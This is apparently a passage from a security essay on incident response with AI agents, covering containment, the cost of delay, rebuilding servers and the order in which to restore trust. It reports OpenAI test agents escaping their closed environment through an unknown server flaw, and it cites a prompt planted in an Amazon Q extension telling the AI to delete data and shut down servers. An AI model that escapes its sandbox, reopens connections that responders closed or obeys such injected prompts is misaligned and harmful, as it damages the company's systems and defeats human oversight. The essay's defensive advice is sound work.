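On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. The failure involved no intruder or language model. The damage was large because one trusted tool could change many machines at nearly the same time. An AI agent that has to repair a thousand machines should start with ten and continue only if those still work.

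Agents can also exceed their instructions without anyone misleading them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to solve a security test in a closed environment, connected only to an internal server that supplied software packages. According to Lee's post for SANS, they found a previously unknown flaw in that server and escaped instead of finishing the test. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks for this test, so an ordinary commercial agent might not go as far.

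An AI agent that works around restrictions is especially dangerous during containment, when responders are deliberately closing connections and disabling accounts. It might treat a closed connection as a fault and reopen it. Its account should therefore not have permission to change the firewall rules that contain the intruder. Its actions should also go into a log that it can't edit, and someone should read that log every day during the incident.

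### What waiting costs

According to noze, the search for a way in is the slow part of an intrusion, and the rest runs at machine speed. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, the attacking agents took more than five actions a minute. If an analyst takes half an hour to answer the phone, an attacker at that pace can take about 160 actions.

A model can decide much faster than that. In Canale's tests, Gemini 4 took about three to six seconds to judge an alert, less time than the July attackers needed for an average action on their busiest day. But quick decisions can be worse. Among the four models in Barnes's simulated incidents, which lasted up to 15 steps, GPT-5.2 first acted at about step 4 and took wrong actions in the largest share of incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about step 11 and took wrong actions in the smallest share. Four models are too few to show that the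 waiting itself helped.

A company can combine automatic action with human approval by letting an agent disable an ordinary account at once while a person considers whether to isolate the payroll server. Much of the human delay comes from looking for someone with the authority to decide, and the company can assign that authority in advance. Lee's SANS post also mentions that the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem covers named human owners for an organization's AI agents and advance authority to shut them down. The same arrangement would work for servers. If the night analyst already has written permission to isolate the payroll server, the decision may take two minutes instead of thirty.

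### Repair or rebuild

After containment, the company has to decide which machines it can keep. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. According to Lee, responders couldn't tell the attacking agents' scattered test code from real rootkits. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* adds that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about.

The same kind of calculation supports this choice. Suppose rebuilding a server costs $500, and leaving an intruder on it would cost $100,000. Rebuilding is worthwhile if the chance that the server is compromised is above 0.5%. Few investigations, whether by a person or a model, can establish that a server is 99.5% likely to be clean. If the company rebuilds the server, it doesn't have to rely on such a finding.

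Rebuilding is this easy only for a company that has prepared for it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure" among the measures that worked at Hugging Face, along with large-scale credential changes. With immutable infrastructure, staff replace a server with a fresh copy instead of repairing it. A factory with a twenty-year-old control computer and no installation disk may have to repair the machine and monitor it closely.

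Rebuilding a server also destroys evidence, so responders should copy the disk first if they may need that evidence. The new server can have the same flaw as the old one, so the company also has to fix the flaw.

### The order in which to restore trust

A rebuilt server is only as trustworthy as the systems that control it, so the company in the example could sensibly start with the sign-in system, then move on to the backups, the build system and finally the AI tools. The company may have to restart some urgent services earlier, but it shouldn't treat them as clean until it has dealt with the systems they depend on.

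An intruder who controls the sign-in system can log in to every machine the company rebuilds. Administrators should work from clean laptops and install the system on clean hardware, using a known-good image that the company stored offline with its digest recorded elsewhere, because nobody has checked the ordinary backups yet. They then reset the privileged accounts, end every open session and replace the keys that sign login tokens. Microsoft's Active Directory, a common sign-in system, keeps the previous password of the internal account that protects its login tickets, so administrators have to change that password twice before forged tickets stop working.

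The intruder may have entered weeks before the 2 a.m. sign-in, so last night's backup could contain the same malware as the live server. Responders look for a copy older than the earliest sign of the intruder and test it on an isolated network. If the only clean copy is two months old, they can take the programs from that copy and the customer records from a newer one, after checking those records for tampering. The backup software also needs new administrator accounts, because an intruder who still had access to the old ones could delete every copy.

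**The build system** turns source code into the programs and images that the company installs everywhere. If the intruder still controls it, each new image may contain a backdoor. The company should rebuild the system from a checked copy, replace its signing keys and review every change to the source code since the intruder's earliest possible entry. It should then produce its images again, since it can't rely on any that the old system made during that period.

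An agent connected to the company's systems may get its account from the sign-in system, its saved settings from a backup and its software from the build system, so it comes last in recovery. The agent's software matters as much as its model. *LogJack* cites an attack on Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, in which someone added a prompt to an extension telling the AI to delete stored data and shut down servers.

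The company should revoke the agent's old credentials during containment and issue new ones only at this stage. An isolated model that uses none of these systems can keep working on the investigation throughout. The restored agent should start with read-only permission and an empty memory, because the intruder may have planted lessons in the old memory. After the agent passes the company's test cases again, the team can let it block addresses and later disable ordinary accounts, with a limit on each action.
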